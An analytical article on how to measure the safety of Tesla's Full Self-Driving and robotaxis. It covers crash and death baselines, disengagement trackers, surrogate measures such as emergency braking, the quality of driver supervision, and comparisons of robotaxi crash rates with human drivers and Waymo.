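One flaw in the national baseline instead makes the expected number of deaths too low. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate spreads that death over the miles of both cars. A tally of FSD crashes counts the whole death against the Tesla, even if the other driver caused it. A matching baseline would have to count the death once for each car involved.

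If newer cars and easier roads halved the deaths expected with human drivers, to 77, then six deaths would make FSD look 13 times safer than people, and 110 would make it look 43% more dangerous. Tesla could greatly narrow this range by publishing the number of deaths in crashes with FSD engaged, along with the mileage in the same countries.

### Software updates

Every total also mixes old software with new. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) raised this problem when Tesla and Google had far fewer miles, noting that both companies kept updating their software, so the newest version had not driven the distance they advertised. Tesla's customers drove about 7.3 billion miles on FSD from 2021 to 2025, according to annual figures in Briefly's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). About half of the 14 billion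 miles therefore predate 2026.

Miles driven on older software are still useful evidence, because many updates change little and a new version may share most of its predecessor's strengths and faults. But an update can also introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed. Deciding how much of the old record still applies takes engineering judgement, however many miles the record contains.

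Airbag crashes are frequent enough that a new version's crash rate can be estimated soon after an update. If the whole fleet used the new version for 30 days at the August pace, it would drive 1.25 billion miles and have around 230 major collisions at Tesla's July rate. That is enough to estimate the new rate to within about 13%. Deaths are so much rarer that a version may be obsolete before anyone can measure its death rate.

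Tesla's dashboard shows that a change can be hard to detect even over a year. Away from highways, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 41% between 2024 and 2025, more than chance would plausibly produce. On arterial roads alone, it fell by 40%, but there were only 10 collisions in 2024, so the interval runs from a 71% fall to a 23% rise. The highway rate rose by 17%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. Tesla rightly warns against reading a trend into the highway increase, and the same caution applies to the arterial decrease.

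Data from Europe may show more clearly how individual versions perform, but the sample is much smaller. RDW must approve every update in Europe, and the first Dutch data came from version 14.2.2.5, according to the website Live in the Future.

### Narrow intervals and biased comparisons

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of crashes. The two groups may also have driven in different conditions, and collecting more miles will not correct for that.

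A narrow interval can be misleading, as Tesla's North American data show. Without adjusting for road type, the rate ratio for major collisions was 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.44. Adjusting for four classes of road raised the ratio to 0.51, well outside that interval. Ten times as much driving on the same mix of roads would have narrowed the unadjusted interval to 0.38–0.41 without bringing it closer to 0.51.

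The interval for the adjusted ratio, 0.46 to 0.56, also doesn't account for weather or for drivers' choices within each road class. In Europe, where FSD had only 12 collisions, another year of driving would make the estimate much more precise. In North America, Tesla would learn more from a few hundred million miles with FSD assigned at random than from another ten billion miles on which drivers choose when to use it.

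## Interventions and the part played by the supervising driver

Crash rates leave out the mistakes that drivers corrected in time. To count those, owners, testers and regulators record interventions, in which the supervising driver takes control from the system. An intervention doesn't always follow a near miss. A driver may brake because the car is about to run a red light, steer because it has picked the wrong lane, or take over because they feel nervous outside a school.

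### Why the counts differ

The FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects reports from Tesla owners, calls a takeover by the driver a disengagement. A critical disengagement prevents something unsafe, such as a collision, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. A non-critical one corrects a less serious mistake, such as being in the wrong lane. The tracker uses "intervention" only for smaller inputs, such as a light tap on the accelerator.

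In *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* (2024), the car-evaluation firm AMCI Testing uses "intervention" for something much more serious, when its drivers must take over because FSD has put the occupants or anyone else at risk. The firm also asks regulators to settle on a definition.

Drivers would count critical disengagements differently even with a shared definition, because a driver who takes over never learns what the car would have done. Suppose a Tesla approaches a stop sign a little fast. A nervous driver brakes 50 metres before the line and logs a critical disengagement, while a calmer one waits until 30 metres, when the car begins to slow by itself, and logs nothing. Experience also affects the counts, since an owner who knows that FSD mishandles a certain junction may switch it off beforehand.

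The type of road can matter even more. For version 13.2 of the software, Fortune (2025) reported tracker figures of 724 miles per critical intervention on highways and 40 in cities. At those rates, someone who drove 90% of their miles on highways would average one critical intervention every 267 miles, and someone who drove 90% in cities would average one every 44.

Two counts from 2024 differ widely on how often drivers took over from Full Self-Driving, and the drivers and roads probably explain most of the difference. AMCI Testing (2024) reports over 75 interventions in more than 1,000 miles on versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3, or one every 13 miles. The tracker showed one critical disengagement every 174 miles on 12.5.1, over more than 14,000 miles, according to Electrek. Chance could plausibly put AMCI's figure anywhere from about 11 to 17 miles, which is too small a range to explain the gap.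 AMCI's professional drivers were looking for errors on city streets, mountain roads, rural highways and freeways, while the tracker's contributors were owners making their own trips.

Tesla's own test drivers also took over often. In 2025 they drove about 22,900 km on fixed routes through six European cities. Tesla divided this driving into more than 230,000 tests, each an encounter with a feature such as a crossing or a roundabout. FSD failed a test if the driver had to take over to stay safe or avoid breaking a traffic law. It passed about 99% of the tests, but there were about ten tests per kilometre, so the 2,267 failures averaged about one every 10 km. FSD failed 2.5% of the tests at traffic lights and 7% at stop signs.

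There were probably fewer than 2,267 takeovers, because one takeover at a junction with lights and a crossing may count as a failure in several tests. Tesla also chose these routes for their difficulty. It reported no safety-critical events, so it evidently did not consider any of the failures dangerous.

AMCI repeated its 1,000-mile test in fair weather in 2026. In *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*, Cannon (2026) reported that FSD controlled the car dramatically better than before, but drivers still had to take over because of mistakes in navigation and lane choice. Cannon gives no new intervention rate, so the size of the improvement since 2024 is unclear.

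### The crowd-sourced tracker over time

Contributors to the tracker log problems on the car's screen as they happen, and the site recognises the most active contributors every week, according to Fortune (2025). Musk has cited the tracker as evidence of progress but has declined to publish Tesla's internal data.

Its figures have risen a great deal. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted the site's underlying data, including records for 387 testers, and found the following averages.

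| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, as of June 2026 | 1,950 |

Gordon Johnson, an analyst at GLJ Research, said that the tracker's figure for city driving fell from 4,109 miles per critical disengagement on version 14.1 to 809 after version 14.2 arrived, according to PWS. Roth attributes most of the drop to the small number of early-access drives on which the earlier figure was based. If those drives had included only one critical disengagement, the 95% interval for the 4,109 figure would run from about 740 miles to more than 160,000, so a later figure of 809 would not show that the software had become worse.

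Roth also looked for a real decline. Among 17 testers with usable data on both versions 13 and 14, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence of improvement and does not support the claim of a collapse. Roth found that drives without any disengagement became less common with one build, 14.3.2, but the rate of critical disengagements did not rise.

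Excluding testers with under 50 miles barely changed the results, which Roth takes as evidence that newcomers had not lowered the average. But the filter cannot correct for caution, because a careful owner with thousands of miles will still take over more often than a relaxed one. The mix of careful and relaxed drivers may also have changed when Tesla gave its whole North American Hardware 4 fleet a free trial.

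Tesla may also have made owners less willing to intervene. Version 14.3.3 of Full Self-Driving added a display of the miles driven since the last human intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. A driver with a long streak has a reason to wait to see whether the car corrects itself. Intervention rates could then fall without any change in how well the software drives, and crashes could become more likely.

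Long streaks without an intervention are also less surprising than they sound. In *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026), Tesla celebrated an owner, David Moss, who crossed the United States without intervening in over 2,700 miles. At the tracker's average of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, about a quarter of drivers would cover that distance without one. Moss had no interventions of any kind, which is a stricter standard, and his total streak was more than 12,000 miles. At the same average rate, only about one driver in 470 would go 12,000 miles without a critical disengagement, but Tesla has a very large number of drivers to choose from.

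### California's reports and Tesla's internal figures

From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles there to report every disengagement, meaning each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. These companies' vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

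People often used these reports to rank companies, although the DMV says it did not design them for that. Each company trained its own drivers, chose its own roads and decided what to test, so one that tested on the hardest streets could look worse than one that tested around a business park. The reports also exclude systems below Level 3, such as FSD (Supervised).

California has since changed the data it collects, under rules that date from April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking as the new safety measures, along with mileage and fuller collision reports. The DMV's proposal defined hard braking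 as a deceleration above 5 m/s², about half of g, for at least half a second, with a drop in speed of at least 3 m/s, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. A sensor can apply this definition the same way in every car, unlike a count of disengagements, which depends on how readily each driver takes over.

Tesla has intervention data from its whole fleet but does not publish it. In its dashboard for European regulators, Tesla cites falling disengagement rates as a sign that FSD is becoming safer. It refers readers to its study of driver fatigue, but that study contains no disengagement figures.

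Outsiders know little about these interventions, and what they know comes from former staff. Reuters interviewed nine people who had labelled driving footage for Tesla and one former self-driving engineer. Two large screens in the labellers' Utah office displayed miles between interventions, and one labeller recalled that the figure "would go up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement. Two described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians in a crosswalk.

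These accounts are good evidence that such failures happened, although Reuters did not see the footage. But labellers see the clips that Tesla assigns to them and few of the uneventful miles, so their accounts are a poor guide to how often the failures happen. The recollection about the screens is harder to dismiss because it concerns a fleet-wide figure. It also fits the tracker's rise, if the labellers were watching successive test versions over a few months.

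### How often people come close to crashing

Tesla's rate of one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles is hard to compare with human driving, because hardly anyone records the dangerous mistakes people make. The closest equivalent comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and then search the recordings for near-crashes, where someone has to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision. SHRP 2, which Goodall used to correct Tesla's figures for road type, was one such study. The earlier and smaller *100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus et al., 2006) recorded 761 near-crashes in about 2 million miles, or one every 2,600 miles.

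The similarity to the tracker's figure is mostly a coincidence, because the two measures cover different events. If FSD starts to run a stop sign at an empty junction and the driver brakes, the tracker counts a critical disengagement. If a person runs the same sign, it isn't a near-crash, because there was nobody to hit. Another driver also causes many of the near-crashes.

A fairer test would have reviewers watch forward-facing video from FSD drives and manual drives on the same roads, without knowing which was which, and mark every moment when they would have wanted to take the wheel. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for FSD.

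Tesla's dashboard includes one measure of near misses for both manual driving and FSD, which is how often automatic emergency braking activates. In North America in 2025, it activated about once every 5,300 miles in manually driven Teslas and about once every 28,000 miles in Teslas on FSD.

### Emergency braking and other substitutes for crashes

Safety researchers call such measures surrogates because they stand in for crashes that are too rare to count quickly. Tesla argues that emergency braking is a good surrogate because the car brakes by itself only when it detects an imminent collision. The same dashboard has collision data for the same period, so we can check how well emergency braking tracks collisions. Each figure below is the rate on FSD divided by the rate in hand-driven Teslas with active safety features.

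| Road class | Emergency braking | Minor collisions | Major collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| All roads, adjusted for road class | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

With FSD, emergency braking fell by 78% after adjustment, but major collisions fell by only 49%. Emergency braking is also a misleading surrogate for collisions when comparing roads, because FSD's advantage in emergency braking is greatest on local roads, where its advantage in collisions is smallest.

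One likely reason is that FSD brakes earlier than people do. When traffic ahead slows, a person glancing at the radio may brake late and trigger the emergency system, while FSD would already be slowing gently. Braking earlier is safer because it leaves more room for error. But most late braking by people ends harmlessly, so avoiding it prevents many emergency activations but few crashes.

Early braking cannot help with a hazard that the software fails to detect. Emergency braking also relies on the car's cameras, so it may miss the same hazard, and the car then crashes without adding to the count of activations. The data fit this explanation, since hand-driven Teslas had one major collision for every 370 activations and Teslas on FSD had one for every 180. A system could also lower its activations while adding risk, for example by braking for obstacles that do not exist. The driver behind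 might then hit the Tesla without triggering the Tesla's own emergency braking.

In Tesla's study of highway lane changes, emergency braking instead understated the drop in minor collisions: it was 82% less common on FSD, while minor collisions were 99% less common. Fewer emergency braking activations therefore suggest some improvement, but they do not show how much crashes will fall.

The supervising driver also affects this measure by braking before the emergency system does. Tesla's European test fleet gives some indication of how large this effect is, because Tesla trained those drivers to use as little input as possible. On local roads, the test cars had 683 activations per million miles on FSD, slightly more than the 654 in customers' hand-driven cars. On the other classes of road, FSD still had at least 70% fewer. The local figure is based on only 37 activations in 54,000 miles, and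 Tesla points out that the software changed during the tests. The figure is consistent with customers in North America preventing many activations themselves, but the sample is too small to show that they do.

Tesla's other surrogates for crash risk are weaker. It counts a harsh event whenever the car accelerates, brakes or corners at 3 m/s² or more (about 0.3 g). FSD braked harshly 58% less often than human drivers on highways and 81% less often on other roads. On other roads it also had 55% fewer high sideways accelerations, but that was still one every 2.7 miles, compared with one every 1.2 miles for human drivers. Hardly any of these can have been swerves to avoid a crash, and most presumably happened when the car took a bend briskly.

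Tesla lists horn use as a measure of safety, although only the driver can sound the horn. A driver supervising software may simply be less inclined to honk.

Harsh braking predicts crashes among human drivers. Tesla includes it in the Safety Score formula, which estimates an owner's collision risk and was fitted to more than 22 billion miles of fleet data. But the formula leaves out driving on Autosteer or FSD, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. People who brake hard tend to follow too closely or look away, and those habits cause crashes. Software could brake smoothly and still fail to detect a motorcycle, so the relationship may not hold for FSD.

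### Errors made and errors caught

A supervised crash rate depends on how often the software makes a dangerous error and how often the driver fails to catch it. Suppose that a dangerous error is one that would cause a major collision if nobody stepped in, and ignore the crashes that other road users cause. Then:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses

If the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99.8% of these errors, they miss one in 500. The car then crashes once every 5 million miles, close to the rate Tesla reports for FSD. Software that makes one dangerous error every 100,000 miles would crash equally often if drivers caught only 98% of them.

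| Miles per dangerous error | Share caught | Miles per crash with a supervisor | Miles per crash without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 5 million | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 5 million | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 80% | 5 million | 1 million |

Hand-driven modern Teslas travel about 2.2 million miles between major collisions. With a supervisor, all three imaginary systems travel more than twice as far. Without a supervisor, the first would crash 220 times as often as the hand-driven cars, the second 22 times as often, and the third about twice as often. Readers can't tell the three systems apart from the supervised crash rate alone.

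Drivers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, because they get less practice and have less reason to watch. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on FSD would meet a dangerous error once a year with the first system and once a decade with the second. The combination of driver and software can even become more dangerous for a while. If errors fell from one per 10,000 miles to one per 30,000, but drivers caught 99% of them instead of 99.8%, there would be a crash every 3 million miles instead of every 5 million.

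Intervention data could separate the two factors only if someone knew which interventions prevented a crash. Roth divides FSD's 5.3 million miles per major collision by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements per major collision. Drivers prevent fewer major collisions than this ratio suggests. Many critical disengagements prevent only a traffic offence or a minor bump, and many others prevent nothing because the car would have corrected itself.

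Based on the tracker's figure, Tesla would have to show that no more than about one in 1,100 critical disengagements prevents a major collision in order to establish that the software alone matches hand-driven Teslas.

Roth instead compares the tracker's figures with the rate Waymo had reached when it began to remove its safety drivers, which he puts at about 48,000 miles per disengagement. He projects that FSD will reach that rate around 2031. The year is little more than a guess, because the projection extends a trend through six data points and compares owners' reports with those of Waymo's trained drivers, who followed different rules.

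A better method is to replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done without the driver's intervention. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles in Arizona, most of them driven with a safety driver. It reports 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and 29 more that occurred only in simulation, after the driver's intervention was removed. Counting only actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total. Tesla has the recordings to use the same method, though the results depend on how realistically the simulator models other people's behavior.

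The other way to find out is to remove the driver. Tesla reported "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles by July 2026, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

### How well drivers supervise

Drivers have sometimes failed to catch errors that they had plenty of time to see. In 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas repeatedly hit emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a December 2023 recall, in which Tesla updated the software of about 2 million cars to better detect and warn inattentive drivers. When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had enough data on 109 crashes to judge when the hazard came into view. In 59 of them, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact.

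NHTSA's files show that a supervising driver with five seconds to react may still do nothing. NHTSA was looking only at crashes, so the files can't be used to count the similar hazards that other drivers caught. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall had solved the problem, which Reuters reported was still open in May 2026.

Where drivers look helps to explain these failures. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) analysed 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off on highways. Drivers took longer glances away from the road with Autopilot on than when driving by hand. They most often looked down or at the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 60 metres in two seconds. The disengagements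 were routine, so the study measured drivers' habits rather than their ability to prevent a crash.

Monitoring systems are meant to correct such habits, but drivers adapt to them. In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 11 out of 14 partial automation systems as poor, including those of Autopilot and the version of FSD it tested. In an IIHS experiment, 14 people drove a Tesla more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot over several weeks and learned to respond to warnings just soon enough to stop them from escalating. Tesla has changed its monitoring since then, so neither result describes current FSD well.

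Drivers may also fail to recognise danger while looking straight at it. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) collected 277 online clips of cars making mistakes under automated control, such as drifting out of a lane or running a red light. They asked more than 400 people how risky the moments before each mistake looked, and about two-thirds failed to see the danger coming. Real drivers might do better, because the participants were watching a screen and could not feel the car move. But the participants knew they were supposed to be assessing risk, which a driver two hours into a motorway journey may have stopped doing.

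Tesla presents three pieces of evidence that FSD drivers stay alert. The largest covers 513 million lane changes that North American customers made on FSD over two months in late 2025. Only 2.5% followed an attention warning within the previous seven seconds, and only 0.6%, or about 3 million, followed a request to look at the road. These low rates are encouraging, but drivers count as attentive even if they looked away too briefly to trigger a warning or have learned to look up just in time to avoid one.

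Tesla found that its monitoring system detected drowsy drivers on North American highways 0.44 times per 1,000 miles on FSD and 1.34 times in manual driving, so the rate on FSD was two-thirds lower. FSD may well make driving less tiring, but Tesla used only 1.6 million FSD miles, about 0.1% of the highway total for the year, and does not explain how it chose them. The two groups may have driven at different hours. If the detector relies partly on how the car wanders in its lane, it would also find less drowsiness when software is steering. The measure also misses drivers who are awake but distracted, such as by a phone.

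The third study recorded where drivers looked in the five seconds before a lane change. Before moving right, 91.8% of those using FSD checked a mirror, a side window or the car's screen at least once, compared with 81.4% of those driving by hand. Before moving left, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%. Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency, but the drivers were all its own trained staff, whose job was to watch the system in European test cars. Tesla says it gave regulators a separate document with consistent results from drivers without such training.

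Even for ordinary drivers, the study would answer only a limited question, because it counted any glance at the screen as a safety check, whatever the driver was looking at, and because a lane change comes with a turn signal, which prompts the driver to look around. AMCI worries about errors that come without warning. Its director, Guy Mangiamele, said in 2024 that FSD's worst mistakes were split-second events that even professional testers had to concentrate to catch. After the 2026 test, he warned that the smoother software would lull drivers into supervising it less closely.

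### Judging the software and driver together

Tesla answers many of these objections by saying that FSD (Supervised) was always meant to work with a driver. It describes several layers of protection: the software, the limits on its use, the monitoring system, the warnings, the instructions to drivers and the drivers themselves. On this view, the system is working as intended when a driver takes over, and the right test is whether the whole system crashes less than a person driving by hand, "even when individual performance metrics may not reflect perfection".

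For an owner deciding whether to use FSD on the way to work, the crash rate of supervised FSD is relevant because they will be supervising it. That rate can be low even if drivers intervene often. Citing AMCI's figure of one intervention every 13 miles as proof that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving confuses how the software performs alone with how it performs under supervision, as does citing FSD's crash rate as proof that it can drive alone.

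If the driver is one of the layers, though, the crash rate holds only while drivers supervise as well as they did when Tesla collected the data. In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people "text and drive", and that it would decide within a month or two after looking at the safety statistics. According to Reuters, Tesla still had not allowed it six months later. The safety statistics came from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, so they could not show how often the same cars would crash if drivers were texting.

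## Driverless robotaxis compared with human drivers

Robotaxis are the only Teslas that carry passengers with nobody aboard who can take over the driving, so their crashes are the best available evidence of how the software drives alone. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA between July 2025 and September 2026, the latest month in the federal file. Of the cars involved, 19 had a safety monitor aboard and 24 did not. Tesla began removing monitors in January 2026, but the file shows no driverless crashes until May. It shows three a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September.

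### Speeds, injuries and who hit whom

For most of the first year, Tesla withheld its descriptions of these crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* recounted that Tesla refiled its first 17 reports in May 2026 with the descriptions restored. All 17 crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026 and involved Model Ys with safety monitors aboard.

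| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | 0 to 6 mph |
| The software drove into an object, a kerb or a parked vehicle | 6 | 1 to 18 mph |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 | 8 and 9 mph |
| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 | 27 mph |

*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) describes 17 crashes. Six of the Teslas were standing still, and the average speed was 5.9 mph. Fifteen of the crashes injured nobody. In one of the other two, an SUV ran into the back of a Tesla that was creeping forward at 2 mph, and the monitor later sought medical attention. In the other, a remote operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence, causing a minor injury.

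Later descriptions of robotaxi crashes are readable too. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 mph and one of its two riders said they had sought medical care. NHTSA's file lists this as a minor injury with hospitalisation, so that label can cover mild events. But Tesla has withheld nearly all its descriptions of crashes on Autopilot and FSD (Supervised).

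These are Tesla's own accounts, and they can conflict with other fields in the same report. In one report, Tesla wrote that its car was stopped in an Austin parking lot in June when an SUV reversed into it, but coded the Tesla as "Backing", according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes. In at least four of these, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took control. In Houston in May, for example, a Model Y hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while an operator was trying to get it out of a dead-end road. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes, and in two of them only the description shows that a person was driving.

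Tesla does not publish the number of successful remote interventions, so crash reports cannot show how often remote driving goes wrong. Electrek stresses that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports contain only collisions. The comparison with Waymo is more informative. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the software and do not drive the car. It has a tool for moving a stuck vehicle at 2 mph, but said it had never used it outside training. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

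The Cybercab has been in eight crashes so far, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved cars with steering wheels, pedals and human supervisors, one of which was travelling at 53 mph in Florida. The driverless cars were all moving at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The supervised crashes happened in Tesla's testing programme, so adding them to the driverless ones would misrepresent the taxi service.

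### Crashes per driverless mile

Tesla had logged close to 2 million driverless miles by the end of September, according to Tencent News's report on its third-quarter results. Dividing that mileage by 24 crashes gives one crash per 83,000 miles, with a 95% interval of 56,000 to 130,000.

Robotaxi crashes appear from the available figures to be growing more slowly than mileage, though Motorhead argues that they are growing faster. In late July, Tesla put its driverless total at 380,000 miles, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. If the total reached about 450,000 by the end of the month, the first nine crashes came to one per 50,000 miles. The next 15 came in roughly 1.5 million miles, or one per 100,000. Chance could explain this difference, so the crash rate may not have changed.

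Late reports could also raise the recent count. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes.

*Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) is also weak evidence that the robotaxis are safe. It reported that both incidents between mid-June and mid-July involved human drivers hitting a stopped or parked Tesla. Even if the driverless fleet had driven all of its 380,000 miles in that month without causing a crash, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one such crash every 127,000 miles. Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" over that distance depends on what it considers notable, since the federal file already contained several driverless crashes.

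### The claim of four to eight times as many crashes

In February 2026, several outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four or eight times as often as human drivers. Electrek calculated the fourfold figure, and Grzelewski (2026) repeated it in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*. Gioino (2026) added the eightfold figure in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*. Both figures are based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles.

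| Human figure | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One minor collision per 229,000 miles | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 |

Chance alone cannot explain multiples this large. Fourteen crashes are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, and even 105,000 is less than half of 229,000. But the three figures are hard to compare because they count different things.

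The 229,000-mile figure is Tesla's estimate, scaled up from its own cars' data, of how far the average American vehicle travels between minor collisions. Gioino attributes it to Tesla drivers, as does EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*, but by Tesla's count its drivers go much farther between such collisions. The estimate includes only collisions above Tesla's speed-change threshold of 8 km/h (5 mph), and the robotaxi reports do not apply that threshold.

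Of the 14 robotaxis, four were stationary and another four were moving at 1 to 4 mph. Backing into a pole at 1 mph cannot change a car's speed by 5 mph, and a pedicab clipping a Tesla's mirror would not either. From the descriptions, perhaps four of the 14 crashes could have reached that threshold: those involving the SUV that hit the creeping car from behind, the fence, a metal chain across the entrance to a parking lot, and a car that reversed into a Tesla. Tesla's estimate predicts about four such crashes for human drivers over the same distance.

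The 500,000-mile figure covers only police-reported crashes, and few drivers would call the police after touching a kerb while parking. It also appears to count crashes instead of the vehicles involved, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year and have roughly six million police-reported crashes, or one crash per 550,000 miles.

EVXL itself notes that the 500,000-mile figure omits unreported crashes, and that including them would bring the human average to about one crash per 200,000 miles. The robotaxis would then crash 3.5 times as often as human drivers. That comparison is fairer, but people probably forget or ignore many contacts as slight as some of those in Tesla's reports.

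### How far had the robotaxis driven?

The 800,000-mile figure is also doubtful. Electrek extrapolated it from a Tesla chart of paid robotaxi miles, which had reached about 700,000 by the end of November 2025. The chart may include miles from the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars run on FSD (Supervised) with a driver at the wheel. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) shows a later version of the chart beside a list of service areas that includes the Bay Area. Crashes there would fall under NHTSA's Level 2 rules, so the count of 14 crashes would exclude them even if the mileage total included Bay Area driving.

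Tesla said on its October 2025 earnings call that its robotaxis had driven about 250,000 miles in Austin and more than a million in the Bay Area, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. At a steady pace, the Austin total would have reached about 430,000 miles by mid-January, roughly half of Electrek's estimate. Using this lower total would nearly double the robotaxis' calculated crash rate.

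Paid miles can also understate the distance driven, because they presumably leave out driving between passengers. At least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger aboard, so the mileage should include driving without passengers.

If the robotaxis had four comparable crashes in 430,000 to 800,000 miles, their crash rate per mile would be roughly one to two times Tesla's estimate for human drivers. Also allowing for chance, the multiple could be from about 0.3 to 5. The published evidence does not support the February headlines, though they could still turn out to be right.

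Even a correct multiple of the human crash rate would not have shown how often driverless cars crash, because all 14 had a monitor aboard who could step in. Nobody knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

### What survives the correction

Some of the criticism is justified. In six of the 14 crashes, the software drove into something stationary, even though a monitor was watching. Two robotaxis hit a chain while turning into the entrance of a parking lot, one in Austin in September 2025 at 6 mph and the other in Dallas in May 2026 at 5 mph. Two crashes are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the software has trouble detecting thin obstacles.

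Tesla also compares poorly with Waymo, which files its reports under the same federal order. Waymo had reported about 50 incidents in Austin by February 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited by EVXL, and had driven 6.34 million miles there by September 2025, according to Gioino. Its cars kept driving after September, so its rate was at most one report per 127,000 miles. Tesla's rate of one per 57,000 miles was at least 2.2 times as high, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 4.0.

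NHTSA warns against using its reports to compare companies, but other sources provide mileage, and uncertainty about Tesla's total is unlikely to account for the difference in crash rates. To match Waymo's rate, Tesla's cars would have needed to drive about 1.8 million miles in Austin by mid-January, seven times their October total. Waymo's count also looks worse because it includes some reports from before June 2025, when companies still had to report even trivial damage.

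But this comparison covers all reported contacts, most of them slight. It doesn't show that Tesla's cars were more likely to hurt someone.

### A fairer method, from studies of Waymo

Studies of Waymo have avoided most of these problems by comparing its cars with human drivers only on similar crashes in the same places. A July 2026 study by IIHS is one of the most useful because Waymo did not write it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how its researchers cleaned up the reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024.

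1. They removed hundreds of duplicate records.
2. They removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or there was no real crash. This eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736.
3. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. They kept any crash in which an airbag deployed, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

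Only 22% of the 736 crashes passed the last test. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, Cruise for 50, Zoox for 10 and other companies for 10. Only Waymo had supplied its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. They calculated Waymo's rate from the 64 of its crashes in which the car was driving without a human supervisor.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where people drove about 222 billion miles over the same period. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human drivers', its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and its rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower.

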